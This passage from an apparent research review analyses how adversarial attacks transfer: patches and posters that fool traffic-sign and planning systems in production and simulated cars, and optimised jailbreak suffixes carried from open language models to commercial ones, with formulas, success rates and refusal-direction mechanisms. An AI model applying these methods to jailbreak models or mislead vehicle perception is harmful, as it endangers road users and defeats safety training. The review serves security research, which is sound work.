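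The number of possible answers may also affect how well attacks transfer. A VLM that recommends an action has only a few to choose from, while the planners choose among as many as 16,384 paths. If a patch made a model in the crosswalk scenario choose at random between braking, keeping its speed and accelerating, two of the three answers would be unsafe, and the ASR would be about 67%. The patches built on other models achieved 58% to 72%, so they could have worked by making the choice random, without the models sharing any specific weakness.

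This explanation fits the highway scenario less well, because the attacker there wanted one particular action, a right turn. Random choice among turning left, turning right and going straight would produce a right turn a third of the time, but the transferred patches succeeded 62% to 74% of the time. Unless the models already tended to turn right, or the scoring confused different answers, the patches pushed them towards that action to some extent.

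The two studies also used different kinds of attack. Noise in an image has to still work after the target crops and resizes the image, while a visible patch can contain large shapes and strong colours that remain after these steps. Zhu and colleagues' detector experiment supports the idea that patches can transfer between model designs, since it compared the optimised patch with a white one.

In *Off the Rails*, however, a patch was a weaker attack on DiffusionDrive than noise computed for each scene. The patch, built on DiffusionDrive and placed on the nearest suitable vehicle in view, raised the planner's collision rate from 1.3% to 13.6%, while the noise raised it to 38.4%. A patch built for GTRS-DP raised that planner's rate only from 9.3% to 10.7%. If patches do transfer better between planners, it would have to be because they keep more of their effect, since their effect on the original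 planner is smaller. Bouzidi and colleagues used only noise in their transfer test, and Fernandez and colleagues used only patches. Because the two studies also used different kinds of model, the existing results cannot separate the effect of the attack from that of the model.

The two studies also used different search methods. Bouzidi and colleagues followed the surrogate's gradients, while Fernandez and colleagues tried random variations and kept those that worked. A gradient search can exploit fine details of one model, so it may overfit the surrogate more than a random search does. The random search may have found cruder patterns that affect many models, but neither study tested both methods on the same models.

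A more informative experiment would build patches on each of the four planners, test them on the other three with random patches as a control, and sort every planned path into a few actions, such as braking, keeping speed and turning. The attack and the measure of transfer would then be close to those in the VLM study. If transfer between planners remained near zero, the difference from the VLM results would more likely come from the models themselves.

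## From model error to vehicle behaviour

An attack that transfers to a car's detector may not change what the car does. Fooling the detector is only a model-level success. An attack succeeds at the system level if it makes the car miss a sign or brake unnecessarily. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), earlier work found that attacks causing more than 70% misdetection could have no effect on a full driving system with tracking, planning and control.

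### Three published attacks on four production cars

To measure system-level success on production cars, Wang and colleagues re-implemented three published hiding attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, using two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, for each. This gives six patterns for each sign, so the study's 30 combinations correspond to five pairings of a car with a type of sign. Four cars and two signs would give eight pairings, but not every car recognises both signs. They estimate that the systems they tested account for at least 33.2% of the commercial sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023.

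The researchers drove towards each altered sign three times at 5 mph, on sunny afternoons with light levels between 25,000 and 30,000 lux. Of the 30 combinations, two succeeded in all three runs, both on a car the study calls C2, and the other 28 failed in all three. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. The re-implemented attacks may be weaker than the originals, which could explain part of this gap, but the original tests also used research models instead of products.

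Three runs are too few to show that any one combination is harmless. The 95% confidence interval for an attack's true success rate is 0 to about 71% if it fails all three runs, and about 29% to 100% if it succeeds in all three. The 28 failed combinations are stronger evidence together. If they all had the same success rate, 84 failures would put that rate below about 4%, though a few combinations could still have a much higher rate than the rest.

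All six successful runs came from two combinations of pattern and car, and no combination had mixed results. If every combination had a 6.67% chance of success on each run, the successes would probably have been spread over five or six combinations. This suggests that the outcome depended on the combination and very little on luck during a run.

The low speed may have made it harder to hide signs from the car. A car that can read a sign from 30 metres away has about 13 seconds to do so at 5 mph, but less than 3 seconds at 25 mph. The slower approach gives the camera about five times as many frames in which to detect a real sign. If the car needs to detect the sign in only one frame, the attacker has to prevent detection in all of them.

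### Why a remembered sign is hard to hide

Many commercial systems need to detect a sign in very few frames. Wang and colleagues found that once such a system has detected a sign, it commonly keeps the result until the car has passed the sign's position, a design they call spatial memorisation. This is sensible in ordinary driving, where a lorry or a tree can block the view of a sign that still applies. An ordinary tracker usually drops an object after it has been missing for some number of frames, but a system with spatial memorisation keeps the sign however long the car takes to reach it.

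To see how this affects an attack, divide the approach to the sign into $m$ segments, and suppose that the attack works in each segment with probability $x$, independently of the others. A hiding attack has to work in every segment, because the car remembers the sign after a single detection. An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every segment. The system-level success rates are therefore

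$$P_{\text{hide}}=x^m\qquad\qquad P_{\text{appear}}=1-(1-x)^m$$

With five segments, the formulas give:

| Success in each segment | Hiding attack on the system | Appearing attack on the system |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 41.0% |
| 20% | 0.03% | 67.2% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 80% | 32.8% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 59.0% | over 99.9% |

An attack that works half the time on the model hides a sign from the system only about 3% of the time, but makes one appear about 97% of the time. Reporting only the 50% would therefore greatly overstate the success of hiding attacks and understate that of appearing attacks. For an even chance of fooling the system, a hiding attack needs to succeed in 87% of segments and an appearing attack in only 13%.

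Wang and colleagues applied this kind of calculation to attacks transferred among six open models. The average success rate of transferred hiding attacks fell from 39.1% at the model level to 12.6% at the system level. Transferred appearing attacks built with the SIB method had a system-level success rate of 64.2%. The researchers estimated these figures from the formulas and did not measure them on cars.

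If every attack had worked in 39.1% of segments, the five-segment formula would give a system-level rate below 1%, not 12.6%. The average is probably higher because a few attacks transferred very well while most transferred badly, and raising the rates to a power reduces only the low ones to almost zero. On the cars, too, a few attacks always worked and many never did.

### How much memorisation explains

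The formula appears at first to fit the road tests. A success rate of 39.1% would give about 12 working combinations out of 30, and a rate of 12.6% would give about four. Wang and colleagues found two, which is close enough to four given that there were few combinations and several of them involved the same car.

The results for individual cars fit the memorisation explanation less well. C1 does not memorise signs, so a hiding attack on it did not have to overcome a remembered detection, yet it resisted every attack. C2, the only car that any attack fooled, does memorise signs. If memorisation were the main reason the attacks failed, we would expect the opposite. C1 must have had some other protection, most likely a detector that did not share the weaknesses of the two public ones.

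The success on C2 is still compatible with the formula, because an attack that transfers well enough can overcome memorisation. A hiding attack on a memorising car has to work at every distance from which the car could detect the sign, so the two successful patterns must have misled C2's detector almost continuously. Even the lower end of the confidence interval, a system-level rate of 29%, would require 78% success in each of five segments.

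The formula also assumes that an attack's results in different segments are independent. But the print, the weather and the car's detector stay the same throughout a run, so the results are correlated. Suppose an attack works in every segment on half of all runs and in none on the other half. Its success rate is then 50% both per segment and at the system level, whether it hides a sign or makes one appear. This correlation makes it easier to hide a sign, and harder to make one appear, than the formula predicts.

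Differences between segments can have the opposite effect. If an attack always works in the nearest four segments but never in the farthest, its average success rate is 80%. The formula then gives a hiding rate of 32.8%, but the true rate is zero because the car always detects the sign from far away and remembers it. The same attack used to make a sign appear would always succeed. A single average over the approach therefore predicts either rate poorly, so researchers need to measure success at each distance.

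An experiment on a car that remembers signs it has detected could separate the effect of memory from that of weak transfer. The researchers would uncover the altered sign when the car reached a chosen distance and cover it again shortly afterwards, so that the car saw it in only one segment and had no earlier detection to remember. If attacks that fail on a normal approach worked in this test, memory would explain those failures. If they still failed, the cause would be weak transfer to the car's detector.

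### Making a production car detect a sign that is not there

The asymmetry between hiding and appearing attacks suggests that appearing attacks should do much better on production cars. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested DiffSign, an appearing attack that uses a text-to-image model to produce pictures that look like graffiti or an advertisement but that a detector classifies as a particular road sign. DiffSign adjusts the inputs to the image generator until the surrogate, a YOLOv5 detector, detects the sign, whereas older methods adjust the pixels directly.

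The team printed the pictures as posters 60 cm wide and drove two production vehicles from leading brands past them on a sunny afternoon. They tried to make the vehicles detect a 5 km/h speed limit or a "children crossing" sign, and placed the posters either directly ahead or to one side. They made ten passes per scenario, with an observer in the back seat checking whether the sign appeared on the car's display. After every pass, they moved the car away and cleared its memory so that a remembered sign would not count as a new success. The attack succeeded 97% of the time.

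This result is much better for the attacker than the 6.67% for hiding attacks, but the attack method, the cars and most of the signs also differed. The formula shows roughly how much the direction of the attack could matter. With five segments, a system-level rate of 97% requires only about 50% success in each, and a hiding attack with the same success rate in each segment would succeed about 3% of the time. So the two studies could have produced very different rates even if their attacks were equally good at fooling the cars' detectors.

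In digital tests, however, DiffSign also transferred much better than the older attacks. Ma and colleagues pasted images into 1,000 scenes and tested them on eight detectors. SIB, built on YOLOv3, fooled that detector 98.6% of the time but the other seven only 5.4% on average, so it had severely overfitted to its surrogate. DiffSign fooled its own surrogate 82.2% of the time and the other seven 82.8%. The SIB result also shows that the 64.2% estimate by Wang and colleagues is very uncertain. If the success rate in each of the five segments were 5.4%, the estimate would be only 24%.

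DiffSign may transfer partly because its images resemble signs, with large shapes and colours that any sign detector learns to recognise. Ma and colleagues asked 121 people whether they saw a real sign in the images. For DiffSign, 21% said yes, compared with 90% for an ordinary sign and 68% for a version of an older attack that contained the word "STOP". Most people were not fooled, but the 21% suggests that the images look somewhat like signs. A useful control would be a poster with a similar shape and colours that nobody had optimised against a detector. If cars also reported signs for that poster, the cause would be a general tendency to accept lookalikes, which an attacker could exploit without a surrogate.

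The test measured the symbol shown on a screen. It shows that the sign-recognition function classified the poster as a speed limit sign, but the vehicle's response would depend on what the manufacturer connects to that function. A false 5 km/h limit is a nuisance if the car only informs the driver, but it could cause sudden braking in traffic if the car adjusts its speed to the detected limit.

### Distance, light and the printed pattern

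Ma and colleagues also filmed their posters outdoors from up to 30 metres away and at several angles, with a camera set up like those in Baidu Apollo, an industrial driving system. They then ran detectors on the recordings. The table gives the share of frames in which four detectors reported a stop sign, in sunlight and with the poster straight ahead:

| Distance | YOLOv5 (surrogate) | YOLOv4 | YOLOv11 | Faster R-CNN |
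|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5–10 m | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10–15 m | 80% | 93% | 95% | 100% |
| 15–20 m | 99% | 44% | 87% | 100% |
| 20–25 m | 97% | 32% | 41% | 100% |
| 25–30 m | 81% | 17% | 62% | 100% |

Distance reduced the attack's effect on YOLOv4 and YOLOv11 but made no difference to Faster R-CNN. Ma and colleagues suggest that YOLOv4 is poor at detecting small objects, which would affect real signs too. Weakening with distance hardly matters for an appearing attack on a car that remembers the signs it detects, because the car will see the poster up close before passing it. A hiding attack that weakened in the same way would be useless against that car, which would detect the sign from 25 metres away and remember it.

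Poor light weakened the stop-sign attack much more than the speed-limit attack. On the surrogate, over all distances and angles, the stop-sign attack worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine (about 18,000 lux), 74.7% under cloud (7,000 lux) and 47.8% at night (80 lux). The speed-limit attack worked in 97.7%, 98.8% and 96.6% of frames in the same conditions, so darkness is not a reliable protection. Even a 47.8% success rate would be enough for an appearing attack on a system with memory. If that rate applied in each of six segments, the appearing formula would give 98%, though the hiding formula would give only 1.2%. Wang and colleagues ran their car tests only in bright sun, so we do not know from them how the same patterns would perform in other light.

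Printing and the camera's processing, such as exposure adjustment, sharpening and compression, could also weaken an attack. The DiffSign results give only a rough idea of the loss. On YOLOv4, success fell from 78.6% with digitally inserted images to 64% with filmed posters, but on another detector, DETR, it rose from 42.0% to 99%. The two tests also used different backgrounds, sizes and angles, so the difference cannot be attributed to printing or the camera. Measuring their effect would require photographing a printed poster in a scene and inserting the same picture digitally into a photograph of the same scene.

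### Errors that last long enough to affect driving

Even when a detector reports a false sign, the car may not act on it. Ma and colleagues simulated a car approaching a false stop sign ten times, starting from different positions. It stopped every time for the DiffSign image and never for images made with the older attacks. They attribute the difference mainly to detection range. In a comparison using real posters, a detector recognised the DiffSign image from as far as 30 metres but the SIB image only from about 15 metres.

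Those 15 metres could determine whether the car stops in time. A car travelling at speed $v$ and braking at a constant rate $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop. At 40 km/h, with braking of 3.5 m/s², this is about 18 metres. If the car first detects the sign at 15 metres, it must brake harder to stop in time, whereas detection at 30 metres leaves enough room. An attack that fools the detector in every nearby frame can therefore still fail to prevent the stop if the sign was already detected from farther away.

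Size and duration were the main obstacles to the simulated attack in *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used a YOLOv5 surrogate to build a patch that looks like a red flower but that a detector classifies as a stop sign. When they put it on a sign pole in the CARLA simulator, the car stopped much as it would for a real sign, which shows that the attack transferred to the car's driving software. When a pedestrian wore the patch on a T-shirt, the car never stopped in ten runs. It did stop when the researchers enlarged the pedestrian until the patch was as big as a normal sign.

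Splitting the pattern between two pedestrians who lined up from the camera's point of view allowed a larger patch than one person could display. Like the attack with a single pedestrian, this did not stop the car when the pedestrians stood still. When they walked alongside the road at about the car's speed, which kept the pattern in view for longer, the car came to a full stop in up to half of the runs. The attack needs a road where cars travel slowly enough for people to keep up. The rates are also imprecise because each set-up had only ten runs. For instance, the failure with a single pedestrian is compatible with a true success rate of up to 31%.

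The formula for appearing attacks, in which a single successful segment is enough, describes a system that keeps detected signs in memory, but the simulated driving software apparently needed the false sign to persist. A system that waits for several consistent detections before it acts will resist brief false alarms. This requirement can also help an attacker who wants to hide a sign, because the system may then need several good frames to accept a real one. Designers therefore have to balance protection against false signs with protection against hidden ones.

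A tracker can also prevent detection errors from changing the car's behaviour. Suppose it drops an object only after the detector has missed it in ten consecutive frames. An attack that hides the object in 70% of frames, independently in each frame, has only a 2.8% chance of hiding it in any given ten consecutive frames. The tracker therefore keeps the object through most gaps in detection, and the car's behaviour can stay the same despite a misdetection rate of 70%. In real video, misses tend to cluster because consecutive frames show nearly the same view, which makes long gaps more common than they would be if misses were independent.

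An attacker can also prolong the error by moving with the car. Sun and colleagues mounted a screen on a leading vehicle, where it stayed in the target's view for the whole route. Their patches remained effective against a modified version of the same planner with the same type of visual backbone.

In *AD²*, black-box attacks that disturbed only some of the camera frames reduced the driving scores of two end-to-end systems by up to 99%. These attacks interfere with the camera's signal, for example with sound or electromagnetic waves, so the disturbance does not shrink with distance as a poster does in the image. They are much harder to carry out accurately, and the tests took place in simulation. Still, the results suggest that a full driving system may not always absorb errors in its input.

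### Other sensors, emergency braking and the driver

A car with several kinds of sensor can sometimes check one against another. Radar or LiDAR may still detect something solid ahead when a patch hides a vehicle from the camera. This offers much less protection for signs, because LiDAR and radar can detect a sign's metal plate, but a camera has to read what is printed on it. Wang and colleagues looked for sensor fusion in the sign recognition of 13 brands and found no evidence of it in 12, so fusion is unlikely to explain why most of their attacks failed.

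A second camera does not necessarily give an independent view. The University of Florida news release *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes an attack on stereo vision, which estimates distance from the shift in an object's position between two camera images. The software has to find the same point in both images, but on a repeating pattern, such as stripes, it can match a point to the wrong stripe and calculate the wrong distance. The researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system of the car behind underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle, which was enough to trigger a response such as braking.

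The researchers found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. An attacker would therefore have less need of a good surrogate, because the vulnerability comes from how stereo vision works rather than from features that a particular network learned. Ordinary objects such as fences can cause the same error. The researchers used simulations and a real vehicle at the university's test facility, which is more realistic than simulation alone but does not test the system a manufacturer ships. The release gives no success rates, so the attack cannot be compared with the sign attacks.

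Emergency braking can limit the damage from an error in perception, provided it does not rely on the same perception. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, simulated this for OpenPilot, driving software that owners can install in more than 300 vehicle models. They changed the model's output by amounts that patches had caused in earlier studies, rather than using patches directly. Their results therefore show what happens after an attack works, but do not measure how often attacks transfer.

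The study compared three set-ups: emergency braking turned off, emergency braking based on the corrupted camera estimate, and emergency braking based on an independent sensor. The system brakes according to the time to collision, which is the gap to the car ahead divided by the closing speed. It applies 90% of its braking force when this time, in seconds, falls below the car's own speed, in metres per second, divided by 3.8.

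Suppose a car doing 50 mph approaches one doing 30 mph. The gap closes at 8.9 metres per second, and the threshold is 5.9 seconds, so emergency braking should begin at a gap of about 53 metres. One of the errors that Chen and colleagues injected makes the car ahead seem 15 metres further away. If emergency braking uses this estimate, it begins when the real gap is about 38 metres, 1.7 seconds late. With an independent sensor, it begins on time. Chen and colleagues conclude that such a sensor is critical for emergency braking, but note that some cars use the shared estimate and others switch emergency braking off when driver assistance is active.

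They also found that, even without an attack, OpenPilot sometimes braked hard only when it was very close to the car ahead. Some near-collisions in attack tests may therefore be normal behaviour for the software.

The last barrier is the driver, who must constantly supervise most systems now on sale. Chen and colleagues assumed a reaction time of 2.5 seconds. In the example above, the gap shrinks by 22 metres during that time, so an alert driver who starts with 53 metres still has enough room to avoid a collision. Steering errors leave less time. In the simulation, the driver starts to react when the car comes within half a metre of the lane line. If the car is drifting sideways at half a metre per second, it crosses the line after 1 second and is 0.75 metres over it before the driver begins to correct.

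This fits their finding that attacks on steering were harder to counter than attacks on following distance, although very alert drivers prevented notably more accidents. Earlier work by Sato and colleagues, cited in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, likewise found that patches on the road could push a lane-centring system out of its lane before the driver could react. When a pattern hides a stop sign from the detector, the driver may have several seconds to react and can usually still read the sign. However, drivers may pay less attention the more reliably the car has handled signs before.

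## Transfer of optimised text between language models

An attacker can also develop an attack using an open language model and then try it on a commercial one. The attack is often an adversarial suffix, a string found by optimisation and appended to a forbidden request. The open model serves as the surrogate, as in image attacks, but text is harder to optimise than images, and the developer has trained the target to refuse such requests.

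Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can only swap one token for another, so the surrogate's gradient, which describes the effect of very small changes, is only a rough guide to the effect of a swap. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible suffixes of 20 tokens, and the attacker can try only a tiny fraction of them.

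In another respect, attacks on text are less restricted, because they need no perturbation budget. The attacker can append anything since, as Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, no added text makes a forbidden request acceptable.

An attack on a language model falls between an untargeted and a targeted attack, because any answer that complies with the request counts as a success, but a refusal or nonsense does not. The developer has also trained the target model to avoid the answers the attacker wants, whereas an ordinary image classifier has no comparable training. Transfer may therefore depend on how the target learned to refuse, as well as on its similarity to the surrogate.

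### One suffix for many requests and models

Zou and colleagues looked for a single suffix that makes several surrogates likely to begin their answers by agreeing to the request. If $q_i$ is a forbidden request, $t_i$ the opening of an answer that complies with it, and $p_m$ the probability that surrogate $m$ assigns to that opening, the attacker solves

$$\min_{s}\;\sum_{m}\sum_{i}-\log p_m\big(t_i\mid q_i\oplus s\big)$$

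where $s$ is the suffix and $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text. Adding up the loss over requests favours a suffix that works on requests the attacker has not tried. Adding it up over models has the same purpose as an ensemble of image classifiers.

The opening is only a proxy for the answer the attacker wants. Xu, Li and colleagues note in *TAO-Attack* (2026) that a model can begin by agreeing and then refuse or give harmless text. A low loss on the surrogate therefore does not guarantee that the attack will succeed, even on the surrogate itself.

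Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on 25 requests, using versions of the open chat models Vicuna and Guanaco as surrogates. They then tried the suffixes on five commercial models with 388 other requests. The table gives the success rates:

| Suffix | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Built on Vicuna (better of two) | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
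| Built on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

Success rates varied widely between commercial models. A single suffix worked on almost half of the requests to GPT-3.5 but on fewer than 2% of those to Claude 2. Adding Guanaco as a surrogate greatly increased success on Claude Instant 1 but slightly reduced it on GPT-4. Running the search for longer could also reduce transfer, which Zou and colleagues interpreted as a sign of overfitting to the surrogates.

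The highest figures apply to an attacker who can try more than once. In the last row, a request counts as a success if any of four suffixes works, so the attacker may have to send it four times. For PaLM 2, the researchers also sampled eight answers to each prompt and counted a success if any of them complied. A rate of 36.1% under that rule could mean that as few as 5.4% of individual answers complied.

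The table may reflect improving safety training, since GPT-4 and Claude 2 were newer than GPT-3.5 and Claude Instant 1. Zou and colleagues warn against relying on this interpretation because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers. This made Vicuna in effect a student of GPT-3.5, and attacks on image classifiers often transfer well between a student and its teacher. Zou and colleagues suggested training similar students of Claude and GPT-4 to see whether attacks on those models would then succeed more often.

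### The dispute over universality

These results led to the belief that an attacker could optimise a suffix once and use it on almost any model. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested this on 13 open models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They used the same search method and the same three sets of surrogates, and optimised three suffixes on each set.

They measured how much the rate of harmful answers rose when they added the suffix. They used Llama-Guard, a model trained to recognise harmful content, to judge the answers because they considered the earlier check for refusal phrases unreliable. They tested each suffix on the 25 requests used to optimise it, which should have favoured the attacker.

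Even so, transfer was inconsistent. Some suffixes worked on MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, but the average rise was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β. Those three models had undergone preference training, in which a developer trains a model towards the answers that people or other models prefer. Six of the 13 models had been trained for safety in this way, and suffixes transferred to them especially badly. The other seven had learned to refuse, if at all, by imitating example answers.

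Using preference-trained models as surrogates did not help. Suffixes did not transfer reliably between Llama2-7B-Chat and Llama2-13B-Chat in either direction. The search often failed on the surrogate itself. Suffixes optimised directly on Llama2-13B-Chat raised its rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average.

The 13 models differ in many ways besides their safety training, so comparing the two groups does not isolate its effect. Meade and colleagues provide a better comparison with three models they made by fine-tuning the base version of Llama2-7B on example answers. Meta had used preference training to make Llama2-7B-Chat from the same base. One of the three models, trained on Llama2-7B-Chat's answers, gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of the forbidden requests in five ordinary safety tests. Under direct attack, however, all three were much easier to jailbreak than Llama2-7B-Chat,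 so a model can evidently learn to refuse harmful requests without learning to resist a suffix. The comparison does not show that preference training made Llama2-7B-Chat more resistant, since Meta may also have used far more safety data.

Meade and colleagues do not dispute the 2023 figures. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, though they found little transfer to GPT-4. They claim that this search does not reliably find a suffix that works on the resistant models, not that no such suffix exists. The two studies also use "universal" differently, which adds to the confusion. Zou and colleagues used it mainly for a suffix that works on many requests, and Meade and colleagues for one that works on many models. The studies largely agree that suffixes can work on many requests. Meade and colleagues found that suffixes that jailbroke the models trained on example answers also worked on new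 requests, including ones on very different subjects.

GPT-3.5 is an exception to the pattern because suffixes optimised on Vicuna worked against it despite its preference training. This may be because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers. The type of safety training may determine how hard a model is to attack at all, while its relationship to the surrogate determines how much of an attack transfers.

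Llama 2's resistance also depended on the search method. Xu and colleagues optimised a separate suffix for each request and jailbroke Llama-2-7B-Chat on 54% of requests with the 2023 method, but on 100% with their own. Optimising a suffix for each request is easier than finding one suffix for 25 requests. A developer can also train a model to mislead the search, as Du, Fang and colleagues do in *TrapSuffix* (2026).

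### Transfer to later commercial models

A stronger search might also be expected to produce suffixes that transfer better. Xu and colleagues tested this with three methods, each of which produced one suffix on Vicuna-7B-1.5:

| Search method | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (Zou and colleagues) | 30% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| I-GCG (a later refinement) | 30% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
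| TAO-Attack | 82% | 8% | 6% | 4% |

The new method did much better on GPT-3.5 Turbo but made little difference on the other models. All the rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 test requests, so 8% would be four requests and 4% would be two. The test set included the 25 requests used to optimise the suffix, and the table has no row for requests without a suffix. The small differences between methods on GPT-4 Turbo and the Gemini models are therefore weak evidence that any one method is better.

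The pattern fits Zou and colleagues' explanation of their own results. Vicuna remained a good surrogate for GPT-3.5, so a better search improved transfer to that model, but it did not make Vicuna a good surrogate for GPT-4 Turbo or Gemini.

Developers have since retired most of the commercial models in these tests, and even Gemini 2 Flash is older than the models on sale in 2026. The low rates could mean that newer models resist optimised suffixes, or that a small model from 2023 is a poor surrogate for them. A rate of 4% to 8% is not an upper limit for current products, because an attacker in 2026 could use a much newer open model as the surrogate. It is not an estimate for them either, because their safety training has also changed. Meade and colleagues add that an outsider cannot see whether a company has patched a closed model or put filters around it, so a failed attack may be weak evidence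 about the model itself.

### What a successful suffix does inside a model

Success rates on closed models cannot show why a suffix works. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, using four open models: Qwen-2.5-3B, Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.2-1B. For each model, they ran the 2023 search 100 times on each of 100 forbidden requests, with different random starting points, which gave 10,000 suffixes. Another language model labelled the answers, and a research assistant who checked 2,000 of the labels agreed with 98.65% of them.

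One study distinguishes transfer across requests, where a suffix optimised for one request also works on another request to the same model, from transfer across models, where it works on a different model. With 10,000 suffixes and 99 other requests for each, the study had 990,000 tests of transfer across requests for every model. It analysed transfer across models only between Llama 3.2 and Qwen, with 9,900 tests in each direction.

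Their explanation uses the refusal direction, a direction in a model's internal activations that is associated with refusing. Earlier work by Arditi and colleagues had found that adding it to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, while removing it makes the model comply with harmful ones. The direction is the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones:

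$$r=\bar a_{\text{harmful}}-\bar a_{\text{harmless}}$$

If $a_q$ is the activation for a request alone and $a_{q\oplus s}$ the activation with the suffix added, Ball and colleagues define

$$\text{alignment}=a_q\cdot r\qquad\qquad \text{push}=a_q\cdot r-a_{q\oplus s}\cdot r$$

They call the alignment "refusal connectivity". The push is how much the suffix lowers it. They also measure the orthogonal shift, which is how far the suffix moves the activation at right angles to the refusal direction. Suppose activations had only two dimensions and the refusal direction were (1, 0). If a suffix moves a request's activation from (5, 1) to (2, 3), the request's refusal connectivity is 5, the push is 3 and the orthogonal shift is 2.

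Ball and colleagues estimated how well these quantities together predict that a suffix will work. The table gives the change in the logarithm of the odds of success when a quantity rises by one standard deviation and the others are at their averages:

| | Qwen | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 | From Llama 3.2 to Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment of the request | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) | −1.26 |
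| Push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 | 1.34 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Variation explained | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% | 35% |

The first four columns describe transfer across requests. A larger push makes success more likely on every model. On Qwen, an increase of one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by about 21, which raises the estimated chance for a typical suffix and request from 2.9% to 38.7%. On Llama 3.2, the same increase multiplies the odds by 2.9, but the chance rises only from 0.14% to 0.41%. A suffix that produces a large push can therefore still fail nearly always on a resistant model.

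Requests that already align strongly with the refusal direction are harder to jailbreak, most clearly on Vicuna. The orthogonal shift is a less consistent predictor. It predicts success on all four models when considered alone, but its effect becomes negative on Vicuna and Llama 2 after controlling for the push away from refusal. This may be because suffixes that move the activation a long way also tend to move it away from refusal.

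Similarity in meaning between two requests, measured by the model's own activations, explains at most 4.8% of the variation in how well a suffix made for one works on the other. This fits Meade and colleagues' finding that working suffixes carry over to new subjects. A suffix that pushes the model away from refusal could help with any forbidden request.

### Evidence that the push is a cause

When a suffix moves the activations away from refusal, the movement might reflect the model's coming compliance rather than cause it. To test for causation, Ball and colleagues changed the quantities directly.

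The first experiment used Vicuna to write ten rewordings of each request and measured how the alignment with refusal and the jailbreak success rate changed. Rewordings that aligned more with refusal were harder to jailbreak, as expected, but the correlation was only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. Changes in alignment therefore accounted for about 1% and 3% of the variation in success. Rewording can also affect success in other ways, for example by presenting the request as hypothetical.

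The second experiment changed the search on Llama 3.2 so that it also favoured suffixes with a large push. Across 40,000 combinations of suffix and request, the success rate rose from 1.38% to 2.14% with the best of six settings. When the search gave the push too much weight, the rate fell below 1%. Favouring a large orthogonal shift raised the rate from 1.45% to 2.65%, but this test was much smaller, with 29 successes before the change and 53 after.

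Both changes had the predicted effect, so the push probably contributes to success. But the gains are small in absolute terms, and picking the best of six settings on the same data exaggerates them somewhat. Neither experiment tested transfer to another model. The only evidence on transfer is the single column for Llama 3.2 to Qwen. From Qwen to Llama 3.2, so few suffixes worked that none of the quantities had a significant effect.

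Ball and colleagues describe this asymmetry as better transfer from a more strongly aligned model to a less aligned one. But Qwen was also the easier model to attack with its own suffixes, so the difference may come from the target alone.

### Similar models share jailbreaks

A suffix's effect on the refusal direction does not explain why attacks transfer between some pairs of models and not others. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) compared 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model 10,329 inputs, made by applying 33 published jailbreak strategies to 313 forbidden requests. Most of these strategies are not optimised suffixes, so this part of the study concerns jailbreaks in general.

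Ten answers to each input were sampled and scored from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful they were. A jailbreak's strength on a model is its average score. A jailbreak counted as successful on the target model if its best answer scored at least 0.5.

To measure how similar two models are, they used 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that a model represents most similarly, and then calculated how far two models agree about these neighbours:

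$$\text{similarity}=\frac{|G_1\cap G_2|}{|G_1\cup G_2|}$$

Here $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the sets of neighbouring pairs in the two models. If each model has 100 neighbours for a prompt and they share 50, the similarity for that prompt is 50/150, or about 0.33. The measure depends only on which prompts are neighbours, so two models can be similar even if they use different numbers of dimensions or one model's activations are a rotated version of the other's.

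The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Prediction was also good for some dissimilar pairs, but it was not poor for any very similar pair. The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

Angell and colleagues measured how well a jailbreak's strength on the source model predicts whether it works on the target. Their score is the chance that a randomly chosen jailbreak that works on the target was stronger on the source than one that fails on the target. This score can be close to 1 even if only 1% of the jailbreaks work on the target. The result shows that similar models are vulnerable to the same jailbreaks, but not that they are equally vulnerable.

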